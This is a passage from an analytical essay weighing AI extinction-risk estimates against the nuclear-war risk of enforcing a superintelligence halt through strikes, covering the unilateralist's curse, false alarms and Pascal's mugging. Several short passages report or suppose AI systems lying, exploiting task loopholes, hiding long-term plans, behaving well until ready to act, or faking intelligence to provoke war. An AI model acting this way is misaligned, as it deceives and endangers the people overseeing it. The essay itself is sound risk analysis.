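| Buck Shlegeris | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war | Within a year |
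| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |

These estimates cannot be compared directly. Shlegeris's 20 per cent includes worlds in which most people survive a war or an epidemic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon and wrote that most people could die if it happened. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic.

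Whether the difference between disempowerment and extinction matters depends on how one values the future. If someone puts the probability of doom at 20 per cent, and a quarter of that probability comes from disasters that would kill everyone, the probability of extinction is 5 per cent. A longtermist could reasonably use the full 20 per cent, because a future that humanity has permanently lost to AI may be worth almost as little as one without humans. Someone who counts only people now alive should use a figure closer to 5 per cent, since survivors with no power over their world may still have lives worth living. Combining the higher probability with a loss ratio for extinction would then exaggerate the case for a halt.

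Hubinger's estimate is mainly a judgement about systems that nobody has built, although many readers thought his post was more about the present than it was. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones would kill everyone.

### What has changed since the older figures

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI took three years. Klainerman recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026.

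Superforecasters have changed their AI timelines too. In a spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters' low 2022 estimates of extinction risk might have reflected a belief that powerful AI was far away, in which case the same people might give different estimates now.

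Opinion about the pace of development has probably shifted as well. About 35 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those questioned in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

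Faster AI progress is a reason to raise the older estimates, because it leaves less time for safety research and makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence with present methods. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Proving theorems shows that an AI is capable, but Yudkowsky and his critics disagree largely about whether a very capable AI would also have goals that are fatal to us and be able to achieve them.

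### The case against relying on the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) set out the main objection to relying on estimates of AI extinction risk in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Extinction by AI has no reference class, or set of similar past events, and nobody has a tested model of how superintelligence would behave. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and informed people's judgements differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the policy could do great harm. This objection applies strongly to a policy that risks nuclear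 war, since few policies could do more harm.

Hubinger's post revived complaints about such estimates. Gold (2026) wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Some people who worry about extinction agree. Harford notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, recently called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Axios explains that inside AI companies, a 10 per cent estimate of doom can simply mean enormous uncertainty.

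Other critics attack the reasoning behind the high estimates. Many of these estimates rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it is far beyond human control. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that this would require a kind of growth we have little reason to expect. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single slow step, such as making chips, can hold back everything else, and huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Rendall and colleagues, who take the explosion seriously, call the paper one of perhaps the two strongest arguments against it.

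Klainerman, a mathematician, was still unconvinced after the breakthroughs of September and October 2026. AI systems now improve parts of themselves, but people set their goals and decide how to measure success. He compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but nobody has assembled them into a cell that keeps itself going. He also asks what an AI would be optimising when it invented something like calculus or the theory of evolution, since such ideas changed what counted as a good answer.

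The recent results weaken Thorstad's case more than Klainerman's, because returns have not diminished fast enough to keep AI from solving problems that experts thought were decades away. Neither argument rules out extinction by AI that improves gradually. But if both arguments are right, people would have more time to notice the danger, and a government would have less reason to strike before it was sure.

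Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their position somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and expect how quickly AI affects society to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Those measures would be useful whether the risk of extinction is 1 per cent or 50, whereas strikes on a nuclear power make sense only on some estimates of that risk.

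Some critics object more specifically to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will cause extinction. They agree that a nuclear war with survivors would be better than extinction, but say he has not justified this confidence nearly well enough to prefer nuclear devastation. They point out that confident predictions about technology have a poor record and that his case was scattered across informal essays with many gaps. MIRI has since answered part of this complaint. Bensinger and colleagues and the 2025 book both set out the argument from beginning to end.

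A complete argument can still leave its conclusion far from certain. If extinction requires five things to happen, and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is only 59 per cent. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that if survival requires three things to go right, such as solving alignment, solving it in time and getting every developer to use the solution, and each has an even chance, the probability of extinction is about 88 per cent. Both calculations are valid, and which one applies depends on whether extinction or survival requires special conditions. Yudkowsky has given serious reasons to think that survival does. These reasons support a high estimate, but no one has tested them well enough to justify one of 95 per cent or more.

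### Why bad estimates may still have to be used

A government that rejects every estimate of extinction risk still has to decide what to do. In the earlier example, where a halt adds five percentage points to the risk of war and the loss ratio is 17, refusing the halt makes sense only if it would lower the risk of extinction by less than about 0.3 percentage points. Someone who refuses because the probabilities are unknowable is acting as if the reduction were below that figure. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) fairly calls the prediction of extinction "a speculative hypothesis" rather than a demonstrated probability, but nobody has demonstrated that the probability is close to zero either.

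MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison is a good argument for strict regulation of AI but a weaker one for strikes, because engineers can estimate the likelihood of reactor failures from tests and experience, and making a reactor safer does not risk killing billions of people.

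How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on what it is for. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does not know how worried to be about extinction, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, as he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This figure could be a hundred times too high and the research would still be worthwhile. If a strike achieved the same reduction but carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a war that killed five billion people, it would kill ten million people on average, which is more than it saved. For a decision like this, even a small error in the estimate could change whether the strike was justified.

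### Averaging over the disagreement

The inequality does not require anyone to know which expert is right. It needs only an average, weighted by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose a government gives 10 per cent credence to a theory on which the probability of extinction is 95 per cent, and 90 per cent credence to a theory on which it is 2 per cent. The average is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.095 + 0.018 = 0.113

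The government should act as if the probability of extinction were 11.3 per cent, although it thinks the pessimists are probably wrong. Most of that figure comes from the pessimistic theory. If the government gave the theory 5 per cent credence, the average would fall to about 6.7 per cent, and at 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. Criticisms of Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore matter a great deal even if they do not refute him, because they affect how much weight his estimate deserves.

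This way of averaging assumes that one of the two theories is right. But a government might instead treat the two figures as rough estimates of the same quantity. Forecasters often combine such estimates by taking a geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of extreme figures. With the same weights, this gives about 4 per cent. The choice of average also matters in the survey of AI researchers, whose answers have a mean of 16 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The 11.3 per cent figure seems better when people disagree about how AI works, but something closer to 4 per cent is more reasonable when they agree on that and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

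Uncertainty can also lower an estimate. Someone who starts at 95 per cent and admits that the argument may contain a mistake should usually move down, just as someone who starts at 0.01 per cent should move up. Ignorance doesn't justify an estimate of 50 per cent either, since the same reasoning would assign 50 per cent to any imagined disaster. A government also has to average over different views on whether a halt would work.

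For someone without strong views about AI, an average estimate of between about 1 and 20 per cent for extinction by AI this century is defensible. The lower figure comes from giving a lot of weight to forecasters, while allowing for progress that many of them did not expect. The higher figure comes from giving substantial weight to the pessimistic theory. Both are judgements, and the break-even risk of war varies by the same factor of twenty. With a loss ratio of 1.5, a halt that removed half the danger would justify an added war risk of between 0.75 and 15 per cent.

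### When many states can each decide

Suppose five states are considering a strike on the same data centre. The strike would be worthwhile only if the AI project there had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. The states' estimates are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, so their combined judgement is against a strike. But if each state can act alone, the one with the highest estimate will attack.

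Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, someone will take it more often than they should, because only one of them has to overestimate its value. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or biased. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, since the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated what the object was worth.

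The chance of a mistake grows with the number of states. If a strike would be wrong, and each state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that at least one does is 10 per cent with one state, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. This assumes their errors are independent. States that share intelligence or read the same experts will often make the same mistake, which lowers the figures for five and ten states.

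MIRI's draft treaty is exposed to the unilateralist's curse because a single member could decide to attack. That member would first have to try sanctions and the Security Council, which would give others a chance to object. They would not have that chance in an emergency, when fear and poor information make errors most likely.

One remedy is to require a majority of the five states to agree, which would cut the chance of a mistaken strike from 41 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this requirement could also block a strike that was needed. Suppose the danger is real and each state has a 40 per cent chance of recognising it. The chance that at least one acts is 92 per cent, while the chance that a majority agrees is only 32 per cent. Someone who thinks that a missed strike means extinction may therefore prefer to let any one state act, despite the higher risk of a mistaken strike.

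Where no voting rule exists, a state can correct for the unilateralist's curse itself. If it is the only one that wants to attack, it should ask why others with similar evidence do not, and lower its estimate of the extinction risk unless it has a good answer. A good answer might be that it has secret intelligence, but not merely that it is more frightened than the others.

The curse also affects the people who build AI. If twenty companies could build superintelligence and nineteen judged it too dangerous, the most confident one could still go ahead. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a voluntary agreement is fragile, and is one of the better arguments for a binding ban. The same reasoning also favours not letting any single actor decide alone to launch a strike.

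### Evidence that would narrow the range

Some of the disagreement may come from people not knowing one another's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. The arguments may be persuasive, or people who are already worried may read more of them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning AI experts to study the best case on each side. But the four-month debate in the 2022 tournament suggests that discussion alone will not get the two camps to agree.

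Thorstad's and Klainerman's arguments would lose most of their force if tests showed an AI system improving itself for many months without human direction, and coming up with new concepts as well as faster code. If the gains faded whenever people stopped choosing the problems and judging the results, a sudden loss of control would look much less likely.

Evidence about AI's goals is harder to interpret. *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, a July 2026 LessWrong post, includes a discussion of the warning signs to expect before a catastrophe. One view there is that current models lie, disobey instructions and exploit loopholes in their tasks, but do not act as adversaries to their makers. Sceptics should raise their estimates if researchers find more capable models concealing long-term plans, especially if training them to stop only makes them better at hiding those plans. Pessimists should lower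 theirs if models become more trustworthy as they become more capable, including in tests they cannot recognise as tests.

Yudkowsky would probably not lower his estimate of extinction risk by much if AI systems behaved well. He expects methods that work on weak AI to fail on the first system strong enough to kill everyone, and that system might behave well until it was ready to act. That could be true, but it means that good behaviour can hardly count against his theory, while bad behaviour counts in its favour. People who do not already accept the theory have reason to be wary of giving it more weight each time something goes wrong.

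The forecasting project that Harford describes also covers smaller disasters, with losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which are common enough for people to check the predictions. If AI accidents became more frequent and more deadly at the rate the pessimists expected, their forecasts of larger disasters would deserve more trust. A new survey of researchers would also help if it had separate questions about extinction and disempowerment, specified a date, and included the odds of some familiar risks for comparison.

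## How much force would change each risk

The argument still needs figures for the added war risk, q, and the risk reduction, d. Both are easier to estimate in steps.

### From a banned data centre to a nuclear war

Suppose a halt lasts thirty years, about as long as Yudkowsky thought it could easily take to make superhuman AI safe. Enforcing it leads to nuclear war if a nuclear power defies the ban, the members find out, they strike, the country retaliates militarily, and the fighting grows into a full-scale nuclear war. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it.

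| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear power defies the ban within thirty years | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The members detect it | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| They strike | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| The country retaliates with force | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| The fighting becomes a full-scale nuclear war | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| All five | 0.04% | 0.8% | 11% |

These figures are judgements, and the results differ by a factor of nearly 300. The low and high columns both assume that the members almost always catch and strike a violator. In the low column every government believes this, so hardly any attempt a violation, while in the high column a nuclear power doubts it or goes ahead anyway. That is why Yudkowsky wanted the members to announce well in advance what they would do. If a believable announcement cut the chance of defiance from 50 to 5 per cent, it would make war ten times less likely,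 even though it committed the members to strike.

Recent history supports a fairly low figure in the last step. India and Pakistan bombed each other in May 2025. Ukraine has struck Russia many times since 2022, and in June 2025 it hit airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in either conflict. But the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted four days, and neither country was trying to take away something the other saw as the key to its future security. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might be a closer comparison. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. The high column uses roughly one in three.

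Once the members have struck, only the last two steps remain. A strike on a nuclear power would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a full-scale nuclear war in the low column, 8 per cent in the middle and 27 per cent in the high. VICE's "inevitably" and the guaranteed retaliation in Yudkowsky's Russian example are both far above this range.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered whether states would attack each other's AI projects if there were no treaty. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Their conclusion is reassuring about an ordinary race, but it does not give a value for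 q, because an enforced halt is meant to make governments more willing to strike, and a low chance of an attack does not imply a low chance of escalation after one.

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that opinions on the likelihood of such attacks vary dramatically, with Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They add that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's AI. A government whose data centres had just been bombed could reason the same way if it thought the raid was the start of an attempt to overthrow it. The attackers would promise to go no further, but Patell and Guest explain that such promises are hard to believe because a state may keep its word while power is balanced and break it after gaining an overwhelming advantage or changing leaders. The promise would be easier to believe if the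 halt also bound the attackers, since none of them would be about to gain superintelligence.

Campaigning for a halt also carries a risk. A later RAND paper found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, warns that people who advise governments could make leaders readier to attack by telling them how powerful AI may become. If campaigners convinced governments that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that it would be uncontrollable, they could raise the risk of war without getting a halt.

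General forecasts of nuclear war provide a rough check on the chain. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and nuclear experts gave 8 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 1.6 to 3.2 per cent over thirty years. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size at 20 to 50 per cent in a century, which is 6 to 19 per cent over thirty years. None of these forecasts concerns strikes on data centres. But in the high column, enforcement alone is several times as dangerous as forecasters thought all the other causes of a large nuclear war were combined.

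### False alarms

A government can also strike a data centre that is complying with the ban, or a site wrongly believed to contain one. Critics of Yudkowsky's article raised this risk in 2023, with the Iraq war in mind. They added that an AI that wanted to destroy humanity might fake evidence of a hidden Russian cluster to provoke a nuclear war.

A false report has since brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, intelligence circulated in the US military that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, CNN revealed that September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI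 chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look sound. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the evidence more closely and called off the operation.

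One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to turn nuclear. Even then, humanity would probably have survived. Boarding a ship is also a much smaller provocation than bombing a country's territory.

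The incident is better evidence of how long a mistake can go unnoticed, because nobody who handled the false report caught it before the operation began. Schuler notes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Enforcers of a ban would have a harder task, because they would have to judge what the computers inside a closed building were doing.

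Supporters of a halt can answer that MIRI's draft treaty requires credible evidence, and that inspections would let an innocent country clear its name. They can also say that the ban is meant to prevent an AI able to deceive every major intelligence agency. The argument from inspections is good for members but much weaker for a country outside the treaty, which may refuse inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, when it had no active nuclear programme.

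Small yearly risks of a mistake add up over a long halt. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the members strike a nuclear power in error. The chance that they get through thirty years without doing so is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 74 per cent, so the chance of at least one mistaken strike is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

If each such strike had the middle column's 8 per cent chance of causing a full-scale nuclear war, false alarms would add about 2.1 percentage points to the risk of war, more than twice the 0.8 points from real violations. If the yearly risk of a mistaken strike were 0.1 per cent, the chance of one over thirty years would be only 3 per cent. The calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, but governments might become more careful after a near miss, or less careful after a long quiet period.

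### The risk of war without a halt

If a halt prevented wars by ending the race, that would count in its favour. Besides the pressures on leaders already mentioned, Rendall and colleagues think that weaker nuclear states might hand launch decisions to AI, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI could reveal where an opponent keeps its nuclear weapons. That would make a first strike more tempting and force the opponent to take every ambiguous warning seriously.

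The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (June 2026) doubts that any leader would let a machine decide on a launch, but expects AI to make people more likely to start a nuclear war. One reason is that AI helps some new missiles steer around sensors and defences, which could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A ban on superintelligence would not remove this danger, because such missiles do not need superintelligence. It also would not have prevented the scare over the Chinese ship. The comparison should therefore include only the nuclear risk that comes from competition over the most advanced AI.

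Experts also disagree about how large that part is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views. Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable, while Miles Brundage thinks unrestrained competition risks disaster. James Fearon, another contributor, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to fight over AGI.

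Nobody in this debate gives a figure for how much the race affects the risk of war. If the race doubled the forecasters' estimate of 1.6 to 3.2 per cent over thirty years, a halt that ended it would lower the risk by about 2 or 3 percentage points. Real violations and false alarms together add 2.9 points in the middle case, so q would be close to zero. This would require both the United States and China to join the halt. If one of them stayed out, the world could face the dangers of both the race and enforcement.

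### Whether threats would stop the work

Critics of the 2023 article also doubted that threats would reduce the risk from AI at all. They imagined Xi Jinping threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. They put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1 per cent. American leaders, they argued, would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would bring further demands. The United States would be more likely to speed up its research, neglect safety and move its data centres out of reach. The threat would then have raised the risk of war, and perhaps of extinction too.

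Yudkowsky's supporters reply that he proposed a treaty, not an ultimatum from a rival. The United States and China would accept the same limits, so neither would fall behind by complying. Both would also want to comply if their leaders believed that superintelligence might kill them. This is a good answer for countries that join, but not for a nuclear power that refuses both the treaty and all later offers, because that country would be in much the same position as the United States in the critics' example. A threat of force would therefore probably help most by keeping members from leaving and by deterring states without nuclear weapons.

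The record of nuclear non-proliferation partly supports the proponents. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are still only nine. Treaties, inspections and pressure from the great powers can evidently hold back a dangerous technology for decades. But the established nuclear powers kept their weapons, while a halt would require the leading AI powers to give up what they are trying to build. A halt would also have to work almost perfectly, whereas non-proliferation counts as a partial success even with nine nuclear powers.

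Another objection is that a world alarmed enough to risk war over AI would have better options than war. Governments could spend trillions on making AI safe. They could sanction a defiant country, restrict its internet access and cut off its chip supply. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by making it harder for itself to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, though they regard this as one option to weigh against others.

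Proponents can answer that the draft treaty already puts sanctions before force, and that sanctions may take years to work when a project needs only months to finish. More research funding may not help either if the work has to be done in sequence and nobody knows how long it will take. Even so, the objection lowers d. Most estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are for the present world, in which few governments are alarmed. If many governments were willing to go to war over AI, they would probably regulate it strictly and fund far more safety research even if they ruled out strikes. The risk without force would then be lower, so force would have less risk to remove.

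### Hidden sites and borrowed time

A large data centre is easy to see, but a country could split the work among smaller ones or build underground on a military base. Inspectors would need access to places that governments keep closed for other reasons, such as intelligence agencies' data centres. The RAND paper that Clark discusses recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres because they make a preventive attack less attractive. Countries that took this advice to make an AI race safer would also make a later ban harder to enforce.

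Supporters of a halt reply that the largest training runs still need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so tracking chips and power use would catch the most dangerous projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but leaves open whether a country could do it repeatedly. It also calls destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so such attacks are possible. But they took place during a war, against countries without nuclear weapons, and destroying a known commercial site is easier than finding a secret one.

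Proponents of a ban mostly accept that better algorithms would make tracking harder over time. They want the ban to last long enough for researchers to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and do not expect it to last forever. Its value then depends on how well it holds and how people use the time.

Suppose the risk of extinction without a halt is 50 per cent. Suppose also that in each year of a thirty-year halt there is a 1 per cent chance that someone secretly builds superintelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that it then kills everyone. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, the chance that someone secretly builds it within thirty years is 26 per cent, which adds about 21 percentage points to the risk of extinction. In the other 74 per cent of cases, the later risk remains. If research has lowered that risk to 20 per cent, it adds 15 points, so the total risk with the halt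 is 36 per cent and d is 14 points. If researchers learned nothing and the later risk was still 50 per cent, the total would be 58 per cent, so the halt would make extinction more likely.

### If survivors build it later

A nuclear war would not settle the problem of AI either, because if civilisation recovered, the survivors could eventually build superintelligence. Yudkowsky hopes that survivors would have "a chance of reaching the stars", but they would still have to avoid or solve the same problem.

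His supporters could reply that a war would destroy chip factories and power grids, delaying AI by decades or longer, and that people who knew why the war had started might be more careful. But those people might instead blame the ban for the war. Poor countries competing to rebuild would have strong reasons to want machines that could do most of their work, and the organisation that had enforced the ban might no longer exist.

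The effect on d is easy to calculate given an estimate of how a nuclear war would change the survivors' risk of extinction from AI. Suppose a halt adds 3 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, and a war raises the later risk of AI extinction from 20 to 50 per cent. The risk of extinction with the halt then rises by 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9 percentage points. This would cancel little of the benefit of a halt that removed 14 points of risk, but almost half the benefit of one that removed 2. If the war lowered the later risk by making the survivors more cautious, the effect would add to the halt's benefit.

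### Two chains through the inequality

The table compares an optimistic and a pessimistic view of the same thirty-year halt. Both start from a 10 per cent risk that AI causes human extinction, so they differ only in the effects they expect force to have. The risks of war from real violations come from the low and high columns of the earlier table. For false alarms, the optimist assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a mistaken strike and the pessimist assumes 1 per cent. The optimist also expects the halt to end the race between the United States and China.

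| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI extinction without a halt | 10% | 10% |
| Someone secretly builds superintelligence during the halt | 3% | 50% |
| Chance that it kills everyone | 10% | 14% |
| Later risk of AI extinction, if the halt holds | 3% | 5% |
| Risk of AI extinction with the halt | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| Risk reduction (d) | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |
| War risk from strikes on real violations | 0.04% | 11% |
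| War risk from mistaken strikes | 0.03% | 7% |
| War risk avoided by ending the race | 2 points | None |
| Added war risk (q) | −1.9 points | 17 points |
| Break-even risk when R ≈ 1.5 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Break-even risk when R ≈ 17 | 100% | 8% |
| Break-even risk when R ≈ 91 | 100% | 45% |

On the optimistic view, the halt lowers both risks, so it passes at any loss ratio. It would pass even if the race had no effect on the risk of war, because enforcement adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that risk.

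On the pessimistic view, the halt adds 17 points to the risk of war and fails when R is 1.5 or 17. For someone who counts only people now alive, it would have to reduce extinction risk by about 11 points, which is more than the total risk. The halt still passes when R is 91, but only if it does no other harm. A 1 per cent chance that it permanently halved the value of the future would cancel out the benefit of the half-point reduction in extinction risk, and no added risk of war would then be acceptable.

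Intermediate cases are less likely than the table might suggest, because the entries in each column tend to occur together. If the United States and China both signed in good faith, defiance would be rarer, the race would end and fewer people would work in secret. If either refused, all three would probably get worse. The signs in 2026 are mixed. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but also quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

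## Small chances of enormous losses and the charge of fanaticism

If extinction is 91 times as bad as a nuclear war, even the pessimist's half-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would justify a 45 per cent risk of war. Many people would refuse that trade even if they accepted every number. They suspect a mistake in any reasoning that bases a decision on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss.

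Philosophers call the extreme version of such reasoning fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous gain, or of avoiding an enormous loss, to any certain modest gain. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it exactly, as the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite benefit, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than having the benefit for certain.

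Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit. A prize V with probability ε has an expected value of ε × V, which is more than a sure benefit v whenever V is greater than v/ε. At a probability of one in a billion, the prize only has to be more than a billion times as good as the sure benefit. Someone who gives up a sure benefit for a one in ten chance of something fifty times better is not necessarily a fanatic, because they might still refuse a one in a billion chance, however large the prize.

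### Pascal's mugging

The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it wise to believe in God. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can use a few symbols to name a number of victims too large for anyone to write out in digits, and the probability that the threat is true does not shrink nearly as fast as that number grows. Multiplying the probability by the number of victims seems to show that one should pay.

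Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would always act on this calculation. He said he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he had no rule that explained why. A reader suggested that refusing might be as likely to save the people as to kill them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance, and with numbers this large even the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying.

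Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will deliver, so he would get an expected 100 days in exchange for one. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

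### When the charge fits

Cory Doctorow's essay *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) compares the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's case for precautions to Pascal's wager. Doctorow does not think present techniques will lead to intelligence, so he sees the precautions as a bet on a remote possibility. Whether an enforced halt can fairly be compared to Pascal's wager depends on the probabilities.

Suppose a halt would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that humanity's future would otherwise contain 10¹⁶ lives, as it would if humanity survived for Parfit's billion years. The expected gain is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁰ lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. If the only loss from a nuclear war were lives among people now alive, expected value would favour the halt even if it made the war certain. Yet in 999,999 cases out of a million, the halt would make no difference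 to whether humanity survived, and billions of people would have died for nothing. Anyone who defends a halt this way is open to the charge of fanaticism.

A consistent longtermist would still reject this bargain, because a nuclear war would endanger the same future. If a full-scale war had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the expected loss would be 10¹² future lives, a hundred times the gain.

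The worry remains for harms that pose little threat to humanity's long-term future. By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would justify sanctions that starved ten million people, as long as the sanctions had much less than a one in a million chance of ending humanity. The worry also remains even though extinction by AI is more plausible than a stranger with magic powers. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who wants a pint of beer and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that buying the drink will affect it.

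An enforced halt that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would be different, because a one in ten chance of saving everyone is not tiny. Even the pessimist's half a percentage point is one chance in 200, and Gregory Lewis observes in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. Someone could still reject the halt in these cases, perhaps because it would be too likely to start a war, but not because its benefit is too improbable to count.

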